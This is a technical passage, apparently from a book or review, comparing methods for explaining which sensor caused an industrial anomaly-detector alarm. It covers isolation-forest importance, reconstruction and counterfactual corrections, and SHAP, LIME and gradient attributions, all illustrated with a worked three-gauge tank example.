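Some detectors, most commonly the isolation forest, never predict a reading, so they produce no separate error for each variable. The isolation forest relies on an unusual row of readings being easy to separate from the rest. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2020) describes the usual set-up, in which each of 100 trees starts from 256 randomly chosen rows. A tree splits its rows at a random threshold on a random variable, then splits each part the same way until every row is alone or the tree is eight splits deep.

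The number of splits that a row passes through is its depth. If h̄ is its average depth over all trees, the anomaly score is

score = 2^(−h̄/c)

where c depends only on the number of rows per tree and is about 10.2 for 256 rows. A row that ends up alone after two splits on average scores 0.87, and one that takes four splits scores 0.76. No term in this formula belongs to a particular variable. The information is still in the trees, however, because each split used one variable, and Carletti and colleagues worked out how to collect it. They call the method DIFFI, for depth-based feature importance.

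To explain a single flag, their software follows the flagged row down every tree. If the row ends at depth h, each variable on its path earns a credit of 1/h − 1/8 for every split that used it. Short paths earn more, and a path that reaches the limit of eight earns nothing, because that tree failed to isolate the row. Dividing a variable's total by the number of splits that used it removes the advantage of having come up often by chance. Suppose a tank level is abnormal, and the forest has just three trees:

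| Tree | Splits on the flagged row's path | Depth | Credit per split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level | 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | flow, level | 2 | 0.375 |
| 3 | flow four times, temperature four times | 8 | 0 |

The level received a credit of 1.25 over two splits, or 0.625 per split. The flow received 0.375 over five splits, or 0.075 per split, and the temperature received none. The flow did not help isolate the row and received credit only because it shared a short path with the level. With 100 trees, such accidental credit largely averages out.

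Carletti and colleagues calculate importance over a whole data set differently. For each tree, they take only the training rows sampled to build it and use that tree's predictions to separate the anomalous rows from the normal ones. They weight each split by how unevenly it divides the rows, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a split that isolates a single row. A variable's importance is its average credit among the anomalous rows divided by its average credit among the normal ones. The calculation for a single flagged row omits the weights and the division because there are no such groups to compare.

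The two rankings can disagree, and only the one for the single flag is relevant to the current alarm. If nine out of ten past anomalies came from one pump, the pump's variables will lead the ranking for the data set even when the current alarm comes from a failed valve. The ranking for the data set is useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a detector relies on sensible variables or choosing which signals to monitor.

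### What the tests of forest importance found

Carletti and colleagues built a data set with six variables, four of them pure noise, and generated 300 anomalies with known responsible variables. For every anomaly the forest caught, the single-flag method ranked the right variable or pair of variables first. SHAP, a general-purpose method that divides a model's output among its inputs, did the same but took 0.22 seconds per row, compared with 0.02 for the single-flag method.

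Carletti and colleagues then used 213 glass samples, with window glass as the normal class and three other types as anomalies, and tested the explanations on one of the three, headlamp glass. Barium and aluminium are known markers of headlamp glass, and DIFFI ranked them highest in the great majority of cases. SHAP ranked barium first and magnesium second. They count this against SHAP, which may be unfair, because the forest could have been using magnesium, and a ranking that matches the chemistry may not match what the detector used.

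The industrial evidence is thinner. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021) applied the single-flag method to rotating machinery and found results comparable to SHAP's in a small fraction of the computing time. The saving matters if software has to explain thousands of rows, but an operator with five minutes to examine one alarm will not notice a fifth of a second.

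A more serious limitation is that the ordinary forest splits on one variable at a time, which creates regions where clearly abnormal points get low scores. To fix this, Hariri and colleagues proposed the extended isolation forest, which splits on a random weighted combination of all variables. But such a split can't be credited to a single variable. *Enhancing interpretability and generalizability in extended isolation forests* (Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExIFFI, a method that handles these combined splits.

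In *Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)*, Arcudi, Ferreri and colleagues (2025) generalize the calculation to cover both kinds of forest. A split's credit is divided among the variables in proportion to their squared weights. If the split uses 0.8 × level + 0.6 × flow, the level gets 64% and the flow 36%. The software multiplies each share by the number of rows reaching the split, divided by one more than the number that go the same way as the flagged row, counting that row itself. If 200 rows reach the split and the flagged row leaves with two others, the factor is 200/4, or 50. With 196 others, the factor is about 1, because the split hardly isolated the flagged row.

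The same paper shows how badly one-variable splits can fail. In one synthetic data set, 100 anomalies differ from 1,000 normal rows in only one of six variables, as they would if one sensor were faulty. The ordinary forest, trained only on normal rows as a plant's detector would be, reached an average precision of 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random ordering would give about 0.09. The extended forest scored 1.00. A likely reason is that five out of six splits in the ordinary forest use a variable in which the faulty row looks normal. On the eight real data sets in the comparison, none of them from a plant, the two forests performed almost equally, averaging 0.72 and 0.73.

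ExIFFI gave the best explanations on 8 of 11 real data sets in the 2024 tests. Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues removed variables in order of importance and measured the detector's accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy drops sharply when the top variables are removed and barely changes when the bottom ones are. The tests show that ExIFFI finds the variables that matter across a data set, but they do not measure how often the top-ranked variable for a single alarm is the faulty one, which is what control room operators need to know.

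*One-Class Classification and Cluster Ensembles for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (Mukhtar, Hirsch and Schweiger, 2024) presents a method that works with any detector because it doesn't use the detector's internals. The method sorts the flagged moments into clusters, trains a new classifier to tell each cluster from the others, and ranks the variables that the classifier relied on. It then reorders the top variables by how far their recent trajectory departs from normal operation. On simulated air-handling units, this worked better than explaining the detector directly. But the classifier compares one kind of anomaly with another, so a variable that is disturbed in all of them may not stand out. The method also needs a collection of flagged moments to cluster, which a plant doesn't have when a fault occurs for the first time.

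## Correcting the signals until the alarm clears

Another way to find the variable responsible for an alarm is to change the readings until the alarm clears. If correcting one gauge's reading returns the anomaly score to normal, that gauge is a likely source of the alarm. Engineers first did this with PCA, one variable at a time. Later methods search for a small set of changes to a neural network's inputs that clears the alarm.

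### One variable at a time

Alcala and Qin call the PCA version reconstruction-based contribution. For each variable in turn, the software holds all the others fixed, finds the value that makes the score as low as possible, and records how far the score falls. No search is necessary, because both numbers follow from the variable's residual x̃ᵢ and its diagonal entry c̃ᵢᵢ:

best value = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ/c̃ᵢᵢ

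fall in the score = x̃ᵢ²/c̃ᵢᵢ

The second formula is the squared error divided by the diagonal entry, the repair that Alcala and Qin proposed for contribution plots.

With the gauge readings (0, 3, 3), the score is 6 and the alarm threshold is 4. Gauge A has a residual of −2 and a diagonal entry of 2/3, so its best value is 3. With that correction, all three gauges agree and the score falls to zero. The best value for B or C alone is 1.5, halfway between the other two readings. Either correction lowers the score only to 4.5, so the alarm stays on. Only the correction to A clears the alarm, and it also gives the operator an estimate of the true level.

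The three falls in the score add up to 9, more than the score of 6, so they are not shares of it. Smearing still gives B and C 1.5 each because, as Van den Kerkhof and colleagues point out, the software reconstructs a healthy variable from the others, one of which is faulty.

### When the right variable comes first

When a single variable has a large fault, correcting it lowers the score at least as much as correcting any healthy variable. A healthy variable ties with the faulty one when faults in either would leave residuals in the same proportions, as happens with only two gauges. With three gauges, a fault in A leaves residuals in the proportions 2, −1 and −1, and a fault in B leaves −1, 2 and −1. Correcting the faulty gauge then lowers the score four times as much as correcting a healthy one, whatever the size of the fault. The proportions depend only on the model of normal operation,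 so an engineer can look for tied pairs before any fault occurs.

For smaller faults, the choice of score matters as much as the correction. Alcala and Qin also tried a combined score, which adds the SPE and T² after dividing each by its own limit. For the simulated faults that the SPE detected, these were the rates at which each method ranked the right sensor first:

| Score | Ordinary contributions | Reconstruction-based contributions |
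|---|---|---|
| SPE | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Combined | 95.3% | 97.9% |

Switching to the combined score improved the results more than switching to the correction did. This is probably because a faulty sensor also shifts the part of the readings that fits the normal pattern, which the SPE does not measure.

The method is less reliable when several variables are faulty. If the readings (0, 3, 3) come from faults in B and C, the software still raises A to 3, and the alarm clears completely. In simulations by Van den Kerkhof and colleagues, reconstruction-based contributions to the SPE were the best of three contribution formulas when one sensor was faulty, but when two were, they did worse than a formula that multiplies each residual by the variable's own reading.

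Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, compared the method with others on simulated and realistic data. Like Van den Kerkhof and colleagues, they found that ranking the variables by their distance from average was more reliable. Both studies created their faults by pushing variables away from their usual values, which favours that ranking.

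The natural remedy is to correct several variables together, and the formula extends to that case. But it is hard to know which variables to correct. With 51 variables there are 1,275 pairs and 20,825 triples to try, and a larger set always lowers the score at least as much as any smaller set inside it. With three gauges, correcting any two brings the score to zero, whichever gauge is at fault. The software therefore needs a rule that favours correcting fewer variables.

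### ARCANA

PCA also captures only linear relationships between variables. In *Reconstruction-Based Contribution for Process Monitoring with Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, Alcala and Qin extended their method to a nonlinear form of PCA. *Reconstruction based stacked sparse auto encoder for nonlinear industrial process* does the same for an autoencoder and adds an efficient search for the set of faulty variables.

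Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoder-based anomaly root cause analysis for wind turbines*, avoid trying out sets altogether. Their method, ARCANA, adjusts all the variables at once and charges for every change. It looks for a corrected reading x_corr that minimises

loss = (1 − α) × ½‖x_corr − AE(x_corr)‖² + α × ‖x_corr − x‖₁

Here x is the actual reading and AE(x_corr) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the corrected one. The first term is small when the autoencoder reconstructs the corrected reading well. The second is the sum of the absolute changes, and this kind of penalty drives most of the changes to exactly zero. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the loss penalizes changes. The software starts from the reconstruction errors and refines the correction by gradient descent on the loss. It then averages each variable's absolute change over the anomalous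 period and scales the averages to add up to 100%.

In the gauge example, the explanation depends heavily on α. In that model, changing a reading lowers the loss only if the reading's residual is larger than α/(1 − α). At α = 0.2 this limit is 0.25, and minimizing the loss raises A from 0 to 2.625 and leaves B and C unchanged. A gets 100% of the importance, compared with two thirds of the score under error ranking. At α = 0.8, the value that Roelofs and colleagues used on their turbines, the limit is 4. A's residual is only 2, so minimizing the loss changes nothing and the alarm remains unexplained. An engineer who adopts the method has to choose α to suit the size of the deviations that matter, and should check that the corrected reading falls below the alarm threshold.

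In a controlled test, Roelofs and colleagues took public data from a wind turbine with 55 measurements and added an error to the wind speed that grew steadily over one week. This disturbed many of the autoencoder's outputs. The plain ranking put wind speed only slightly ahead of a generator bearing temperature. ARCANA assigned wind speed over 80% of the importance, and no other variable reached 10%.

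The same team then examined two anomalies at an offshore wind farm with about 250 measurements per turbine. The first came from a broken wind speed sensor. ARCANA gave the sensor 45% and the relative wind direction 15%. Plain errors also ranked the sensor first, but with unrelated signals close behind. The second anomaly appeared after staff refitted part of the power converter, which changed the conductance of its cooling water. Plain errors ranked a voltage first, while ARCANA ranked the water's conductivity first, though with only about 12%. The team could not explain why a temperature came second. Nothing had failed in this turbine. The model had not been trained on data from the refitted converter and needed retraining.

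More recent evidence comes from heating. Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, used ARCANA on the units that transfer heat from a city's network to a building. They worked through three faults that customers had reported and technicians had confirmed:

| Confirmed cause | Variable that ARCANA ranked first |
|---|---|
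| Hot-water controller left in night mode | Temperature setpoint for hot water, which had dropped from 65 °C to 10 °C |
| Defective pressure regulator | Flow from the network, which was near zero |
| Slow pump filling a storage tank | Temperature at the top of the tank (55%) |

Only the setpoint leads directly to the cause, while the other two variables are symptoms close to it. For the slow pump, the second-ranked variable (15%) was the setpoint of a control valve, which the controller had probably opened further to make up for the missing heat. These are only three of 73 recorded faults, so they do not show how often the top of the ranking would lead a technician to the right part.

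### Counterfactual explanations

A corrected reading that would not have raised the alarm is a counterfactual explanation because it shows what would have had to be different. Researchers usually judge it by its validity (whether the detector scores it as normal), its sparsity (how few variables it changes), its distance from the real reading, and its plausibility (whether the plant could have produced it).

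Srinivasan, Singapura Ravi and colleagues (2025), most of them at the truck maker Scania, argue in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that a search free to change every signal spreads the explanation over all of them. Their software therefore first selects the signals whose error exceeds three quarters of the window's 90th-percentile error in more than 90% of the time steps. The search then changes only those signals, for up to 75,000 search steps. Their window has 64 time steps, so a signal must be above the limit in at least 58 of them, and a fault that began halfway through the window may leave no signal selected.

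They tested the method on SKAB, a public benchmark recorded on a small rig that pumps water around a loop (8 signals), and on data from a truck in the field (11 signals). They compared it with a search over all signals and with the autoencoder's own reconstruction, which also amounts to a suggestion of what normal readings would look like. Sparsity here is the share of signals changed, so lower is better:

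| Data | Method | Validity | Sparsity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKAB | Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.246 |
| SKAB | Search over all signals | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.214 |
| SKAB | Search over selected signals | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.150 |
| Truck | Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.140 |
| Truck | Search over all signals | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.200 |
| Truck | Search over selected signals | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.156 |

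Selecting signals before correcting them leaves an operator with only one or two to look at. On the truck data this did not reduce validity, and 1,338 of 1,350 explanations were valid. On SKAB, a third of the explanations failed to clear the alarm.

The SKAB detector also raised 1,573 false alarms out of 4,361. The method produced a valid counterfactual for 68% of them, the same rate as for the real anomalies. A valid counterfactual therefore doesn't indicate whether anything is wrong with the machine, and an operator who receives one has no more reason to believe the alarm than before.

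Srinivasan and colleagues describe two cases in detail that show what an engineer can do with a good correction. On the truck, signal 7 went flat. In normal driving its median correlation with signal 8 is 0.99, and the counterfactual restored the missing movement, with a correlation of 0.93. From this an engineer who knows the truck can conclude that the sensor for signal 7 has broken. On the water rig, a rotor was out of balance. The method selected the two vibration signals, and its counterfactual showed both at a lower level. No signal on the rig measures balance, so the engineer has to know that strong vibration often comes from an unbalanced rotor. In both cases the shape of the correction adds information that a ranking lacks, since a signal that should have moved suggests a different fault from one that should have been lower.

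### Several corrections for one alarm

Raising gauge A to 3 clears the alarm on the tank, and so does lowering both B and C to 0. ARCANA selects the change to A because it is smaller. Roelofs and colleagues justify this choice by assuming that a failure is local and affects only a few measurements. This is reasonable if gauges fail independently, but B and C might share a power supply and could then fail together.

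They acknowledge that most failures have more than one possible explanation, because sensor readings are correlated, and suggest extending the method to return several. This could be more useful to an operator than a single answer. An operator who sees both corrections for the tank knows to check whether the level is high or average.

### Corrections that no plant could produce

If an outlet valve opens by mistake, the outflow from a tank rises and its level drops. A sparse correction might restore the level but leave the outflow high. This may clear the alarm if the detector has only loosely learned the link between the two, but the corrected data would show a tank that stays full while losing water. Sparsity conflicts with plausibility here because a real fault disturbs several variables, and correcting only one leaves the others still showing the fault's effects.

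*What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey, says that correlations between variables make plausible counterfactuals particularly hard to produce, and concludes that no method can do best on every measure at once. According to *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026), existing methods borrow pieces of real recordings, enforce realism only indirectly, or do nothing to preserve realistic behaviour over time. It measures plausibility as the average distance from the counterfactual to its nearest neighbours among real examples, and a plant could do the same with its records of normal operation. In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to produce realistic counterfactuals, which scored 18.7% higher on plausibility than earlier methods and were the easiest to interpret in a human study. Their data were radar recordings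 of gestures and handwritten letters, with many examples of each class, whereas a plant has many examples of normal operation but few of each fault.

In *Algorithmic Recourse in Abnormal Multivariate Time Series*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a model to predict each variable from the recent past of all of them, and treat whatever it cannot predict at a given moment as a shock from outside. To explain an anomaly, they change the shocks at the moment it began, then recalculate the following readings step by step from the corrected values. They look for the most likely change that keeps the later scores below the alarm threshold.

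For the tank, correcting the outflow at the start would also restore the level afterwards, so a single change could account for both signals. This works only if the model has correctly learned how one variable affects the other. Han and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic data sets and one real one. Their worked example is a computing cluster that runs short of memory.

### Normal according to the detector

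A correction can also clear the alarm by moving the readings to a state that the detector wrongly scores as normal. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that PCA and linear autoencoders reconstruct some points perfectly, no matter how far those points are from all normal data. In experiments on tabular data and images, they found the same behaviour in nonlinear autoencoders.

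Suppose the three gauges read (0, 8, 8). Raising A to 8 brings the reconstruction error to zero, so this correction is valid and changes only one variable. But the corrected readings put the tank 8 standard deviations above its average level, a state the plant has almost certainly never recorded. A search that minimises only reconstruction error could still return this correction.

Including T² in the score would rule out that correction, because T² for (8, 8, 8) is 64 and a typical limit is about 7. Any correction that satisfies both limits has to lower B and C. The smallest one lowers them from 8 to about 3.4 and raises A only to about 1. This correction identifies the faulty gauges if B and C have stuck at a high reading. But if the tank is overfull and A has frozen, an operator who follows it will dismiss two working gauges and trust the broken one while the tank overflows. Every method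 that corrects readings towards normal assumes that the plant would be normal but for the variables it changes, and that assumption is false when the tank is overfull.

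## Dividing the anomaly score among the sensors

Correction methods give a number only to the few variables that the software has to change. A more general family gives every variable a share of the detector's output. Most of these methods come from research on image and text classifiers, and engineers later adapted them to plant data.

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only need to query the detector, so they work with any detector. Saliency maps and integrated gradients use the derivatives of its score, so they need a differentiable model such as a neural network. They don't help with an isolation forest, because its score changes in steps.

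### A linear model near the alarm

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME). LIME assumes that even a complicated model behaves almost linearly near a particular input.

The software makes many altered copies of the flagged readings. In each copy it keeps a random selection of the variables and replaces the others with something neutral. With text this means deleting words, and with images it means greying out patches. For a sensor, the obvious neutral value is its average. The software runs the detector on every copy and fits a linear model to the results:

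score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if variable i kept its real reading in that copy and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is the attribution of variable i. Copies closer to the real readings count more in the fit. A copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly this weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, the software first picks a fixed number of variables and fits wᵢ only for those.

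Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network. They warn that if the model is strongly curved even near the input, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. The software can measure how well the linear model fits the copies and report this to the user.

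### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to explain models under the name SHAP. The variables are the players, and the anomaly score is the amount to divide:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

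- φᵢ is the share of variable i, and d is the number of variables.
- S is a set of variables that does not include i. The sum Σ runs over all such sets, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the detector's score when the variables in S keep their real readings and all others take reference values.
- v(S ∪ {i}) is the score when variable i keeps its real reading too. The second bracket is therefore the change that i's real reading makes.
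- |S| is the number of variables in S, and the exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.
- The first bracket is a weight. If the software restored the real readings one at a time in random order, this would be the probability that exactly the variables in S came before i. With three variables it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when it has two.

The shares add up to the score of the flagged readings minus the score of the reference, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values have this property and two others. The second is that a missing variable gets a share of zero. The third is that a variable's share never falls when the model changes so that the variable adds at least as much to the score as before with every combination of the other variables. The proof assumes that the replacement for a missing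 reading has already been chosen, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

### The three gauges in full

The readings of the three gauges are (0, 3, 3), because gauge A has frozen at its average while the tank stands at 3. Suppose the reference is the average of every gauge, (0, 0, 0). Three variables give eight combinations:

| Real readings kept | Readings the detector receives | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
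| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 3, 0) | 1 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 |
| C | (0, 0, 3) | 1 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |
| A and B | (0, 3, 0) | 1 | 6 |
| A and C | (0, 0, 3) | 1 | 6 |
| B and C | (0, 3, 3) | 2 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 |
| A, B and C | (0, 3, 3) | 2 | 6 |

For gauge B, the sets S are the empty set, A alone, C alone, and A with C:

φ_B = 1/3 × (6 − 0) + 1/6 × (6 − 0) + 1/6 × (6 − 6) + 1/3 × (6 − 6) = 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3

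Gauge C gets 3 by the same calculation. Keeping A's real reading never changes the score, so A gets 0 even though it is the frozen gauge. The shares add up to 6, as they should, but the two working gauges get the whole score.

The arithmetic is right. The problem is the reference, which describes a tank at its average level, while the real tank stands at 3. Compared with an average tank, B and C are the gauges that have moved. Gauge A reads exactly its reference value, so replacing its reading with that value doesn't change the score. For any detector, a sensor stuck at its reference value always gets a share of zero. With (3, 3, 3) as the reference, A would get the whole 6.

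Lundberg and Lee define v(S) more carefully than this calculation does, as the expected score given the readings in S. If B reads 3, then the missing gauges should read about 3 as well. This expectation is hard to compute, so they offer two simplifying assumptions. If the variables are independent, the software can fill the gaps with readings drawn from normal data. If the model is also linear, the software can use the average readings instead. Both assumptions are wrong for the tank, because its gauges normally move together and the score is a sum of squares.

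LIME would do no better with the same eight combinations. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit has w₀ = 1.5 and weights of 0, 3 and 3. This fit misses each score by 1.5, a quarter of the score that raised the alarm. It also predicts 7.5 for the real readings instead of 6, since LIME does not require the parts to add up to the actual score.

A single number per gauge also hides how the readings act together. B's real reading alone brings the score to 6, and so does C's, but both together still give only 6. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) similarly argues that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA concentrate on individual variables and miss the interactions between sensors and actuators on which a water system depends. It proposes factorization machines, models that represent such interactions explicitly.

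### Too many combinations

With 51 variables there are 2⁵¹ combinations, or about 2.3 quadrillion. A computer that scored a million a second would need 71 years. Lundberg and Lee's answer is Kernel SHAP, which scores only a sample of combinations and fits a linear model to them, much as LIME does. The difference lies mainly in the weights. A combination that keeps k of the d real readings gets the weight

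(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the linear model to match the reference and the flagged readings exactly, and so makes the shares add up. For the three gauges, each of the other six combinations gets a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns 0, 3 and 3 again.

The reference is often a background set of recorded readings. The software scores each combination once with every background reading and averages the results, so a set of 500 readings multiplies the number of detector runs by 500.

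### Several lines instead of one

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed their method for security software, in which a neural network might look for malicious PDF files or for the places where functions start in program code. They objected that LIME assumes a straight boundary and independent inputs. LEMNA fits a mixture of K linear models:

score ≈ π₁(β₁z + ε₁) + π₂(β₂z + ε₂) + … + π_K(β_K z + ε_K)

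Here z is the altered copy, each β is a list of coefficients, one per input, each π is the weight of one linear model, and each ε is an error term. The software alternates between assigning the copies to the linear models and refitting each model to its copies until the result stops changing. It then picks the linear model that best matches the detector near the flagged sample and ranks the inputs by that model's coefficients.

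To handle dependent inputs, LEMNA limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring inputs may differ in total. This suits program code, where adjacent bytes are related. In plant data, successive readings of one sensor are also related, but two sensors may be adjacent only because of the order in which the columns were exported. Guo and colleagues set the limit at 0.0001 for program code and at 10,000 for the PDF features, which are fairly independent. Plant data contain both related and unrelated neighbours, so neither value is an obvious choice.

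LEMNA used 500 copies per explanation and took about ten seconds. The experiments covered only the two security tasks, where LEMNA matched the classifiers more closely than LIME did. SHAP was also tried, but it was very slow and less accurate than LIME.

### Using the detector's derivatives

A saliency map is the list of derivatives of the score with respect to each reading. Each derivative measures how fast the score would change if that reading moved slightly, and a neural network can compute all of them in one backward pass. For the three gauges, the derivative is twice the distance from the mean:

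2 × (0 − 2) = −4 for A, and 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 for B and for C

Ranking the sensors by the size of their derivatives puts the frozen gauge, A, first. The calculation uses no reference, so it avoids the mistake in the Shapley calculation. However, A's derivative is negative because raising its reading would lower the score, so software that sorted the signed values would put A last.

A derivative shows only how the score responds to small changes in a reading, which can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Neural networks contain many units that flatten out in this way, so a sensor that is wildly wrong can have a derivative close to zero.

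Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over the straight path from a reference x′ to the real readings x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂score/∂xᵢ at [x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the readings move from the reference to their real values. The software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. As with Shapley values, the shares add up to the difference between the two scores.

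With the average as the reference, the gauge readings move from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 3), and the derivatives change steadily from zero to −4, 2 and 2, so their averages are −2, 1 and 1. Multiplying these by the distances moved (0, 3 and 3) gives shares of 0, 3 and 3. The wrong reference distorts this method's result in exactly the same way.

The two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a reference of zero for both. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the first input, whereas Shapley values split it equally. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Their stronger objection is that Shapley values require running the network on mixtures of real and reference values that may not have appeared in its training data. The readings (0, 3, 0) in the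 gauge example are such a mixture, because no healthy tank produces them.

They also argued that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four sets of conditions under which the method is unique. Like the theorem about Shapley values, these results concern how to divide the score once someone has chosen a reference.

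Fung and colleagues also tried SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over several copies of the input with random noise added, and expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over references drawn from the training data. In their benchmark, neither method did better than the plain saliency map on plant detectors, and integrated gradients did not either.

The methods make quite different demands on the detector:

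| Method | What it needs from the detector | Typical number of runs | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | scores for altered readings | thousands | yes |
| Kernel SHAP | scores for altered readings | thousands, times the size of the background set | yes |
| LEMNA | scores for altered readings | hundreds | yes |
| Saliency map | derivatives | 1 | no |
| Integrated gradients | derivatives along a path | 20 to 300 | no |

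### Which output to explain

A forecasting detector for SWaT returns 51 predictions, rather than one probability per class as a classifier does, so the engineer has to decide which number to explain. For saliency maps and the other derivative methods, Fung and colleagues used the average squared error over all variables. The available software for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA is designed for a single output, so with these methods they followed earlier work and explained only the variable with the largest error.

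The gauges show the difference. The total score is the sum of three errors, and Shapley values have the convenient property that the shares of a sum are the sums of the shares. These are the results with the average as the reference:

| Error explained | Size | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Error of B | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Error of C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
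| Total score | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

An engineer who explains only A's error accounts for only 4 of the 6 points. The bigger risk is explaining the wrong variable's error. In Alcala and Qin's example, smearing always gives the largest errors to healthy variables, so the software would explain why a working sensor looked wrong. Explaining the total avoids having to choose a variable, but it combines effects of opposite sign. C's real reading adds 2 to its own error and takes 1 off B's because the two gauges agree, but the total does not show these separate effects.

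Giurgiu and Schumann (2019), in *Additive Explanations for Anomalies Detected from Multivariate Temporal Data*, list variables from largest error to smallest until the list covers at least 85% of the total error, then run Kernel SHAP once for each listed variable. For the tank, the list would contain all three gauges because A and B cover only 83%.

This method explains the value the autoencoder expected rather than the error, so it matters whether a variable pushes that value up or down. For gauge A, the expected value is 2 and the real reading is 0. A variable that pushes the expected value up moves it further from the reading and counts as contributing to the anomaly, while one that pushes it down counts as counteracting it. Ranking variables by their errors cannot make this distinction.

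In a test on data-storage systems with 798 signals, between 20 and 95 signals were needed to cover 85% of the error. The explanations shortened the list of signals by 30% to 50%. The data had no labels, and experts had confirmed only some of the anomalies, so the shorter list is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. The method needs up to 95 runs of Kernel SHAP to explain one anomaly.

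Giurgiu and Schumann also averaged each signal over the whole window, because Kernel SHAP expects one row of numbers. After averaging, a pressure that swings equally far above and below its normal value would look normal.

### Fifty time steps at once

Without averaging, each of the 2,550 readings in a 50-step SWaT window gets its own share of the anomaly score. That is too many for an operator to use, so the software usually adds up the shares of each sensor's 50 readings. The sum takes little computation, but the shares are calculated from unrealistic mixtures of actual readings and average values. For example, replacing a few scattered seconds of a tank level with average values makes the signal jump back and forth, which no real tank would do.

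*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) forms the groups before the calculation instead. The formula stays the same, but each player is a group of inputs that the software keeps or replaces together. A group can be one sensor over the whole window, all sensors at one time step, or all sensors in one stage of the plant. This reduces the 2,550 inputs to 51, 50 or, on SWaT, 6 players respectively. ShaTS draws a set number of combinations of each size, with more of the larger sizes, rather than drawing them entirely at random.

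They tested the method on SWaT with windows of ten seconds. Seven of the 51 components never changed, which left 44. Encoding the states of valves and pumps as separate columns gave 69 columns, or 690 inputs per window. They compared ShaTS with Kernel SHAP shares that they added up afterwards, and averaged each component's share over the whole attack. The detector had caught 21 attacks:

| Ranked first | ShaTS | Kernel SHAP, summed afterwards |
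|---|---|---|
| An attacked sensor or actuator | 14 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| An attacked stage of the plant | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

In one attack on a chemical sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the score, while the summed version gave it 17.8% and ranked another sensor slightly higher. However, a high percentage does not always identify the attacked component. In two attacks involving pump P101, ShaTS gave 88.0% and 91.6% of the score to P102, another pump in the same stage that had not been attacked. In an attack on an inlet valve, it ranked the tank level first, although that was a symptom of the attack.

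Grouping the shares by time step instead shows when the abnormal readings began. Nine of the attacks started or ended in the test data. At the start of an attack, the newest readings in the window got the largest shares, and at the end only the oldest readings still contributed to the score.

These results are less relevant to ordinary plant detectors than they seem. The detector was a classifier trained on labelled attacks, which plants rarely have, and it returned one probability rather than 51 errors. Attacks made up 12.1% of the 500 background windows, so the reference was not purely normal operation. The team cut the recording into 1,000-second blocks and tested on the last 200 seconds of each, so an attack as long as the seven-minute one on the level sensor would also have supplied training data. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MOON*, also rank variables with SHAP values from a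 classifier trained on labelled anomalies, and report explanations up to 10.8% better than those of earlier methods.

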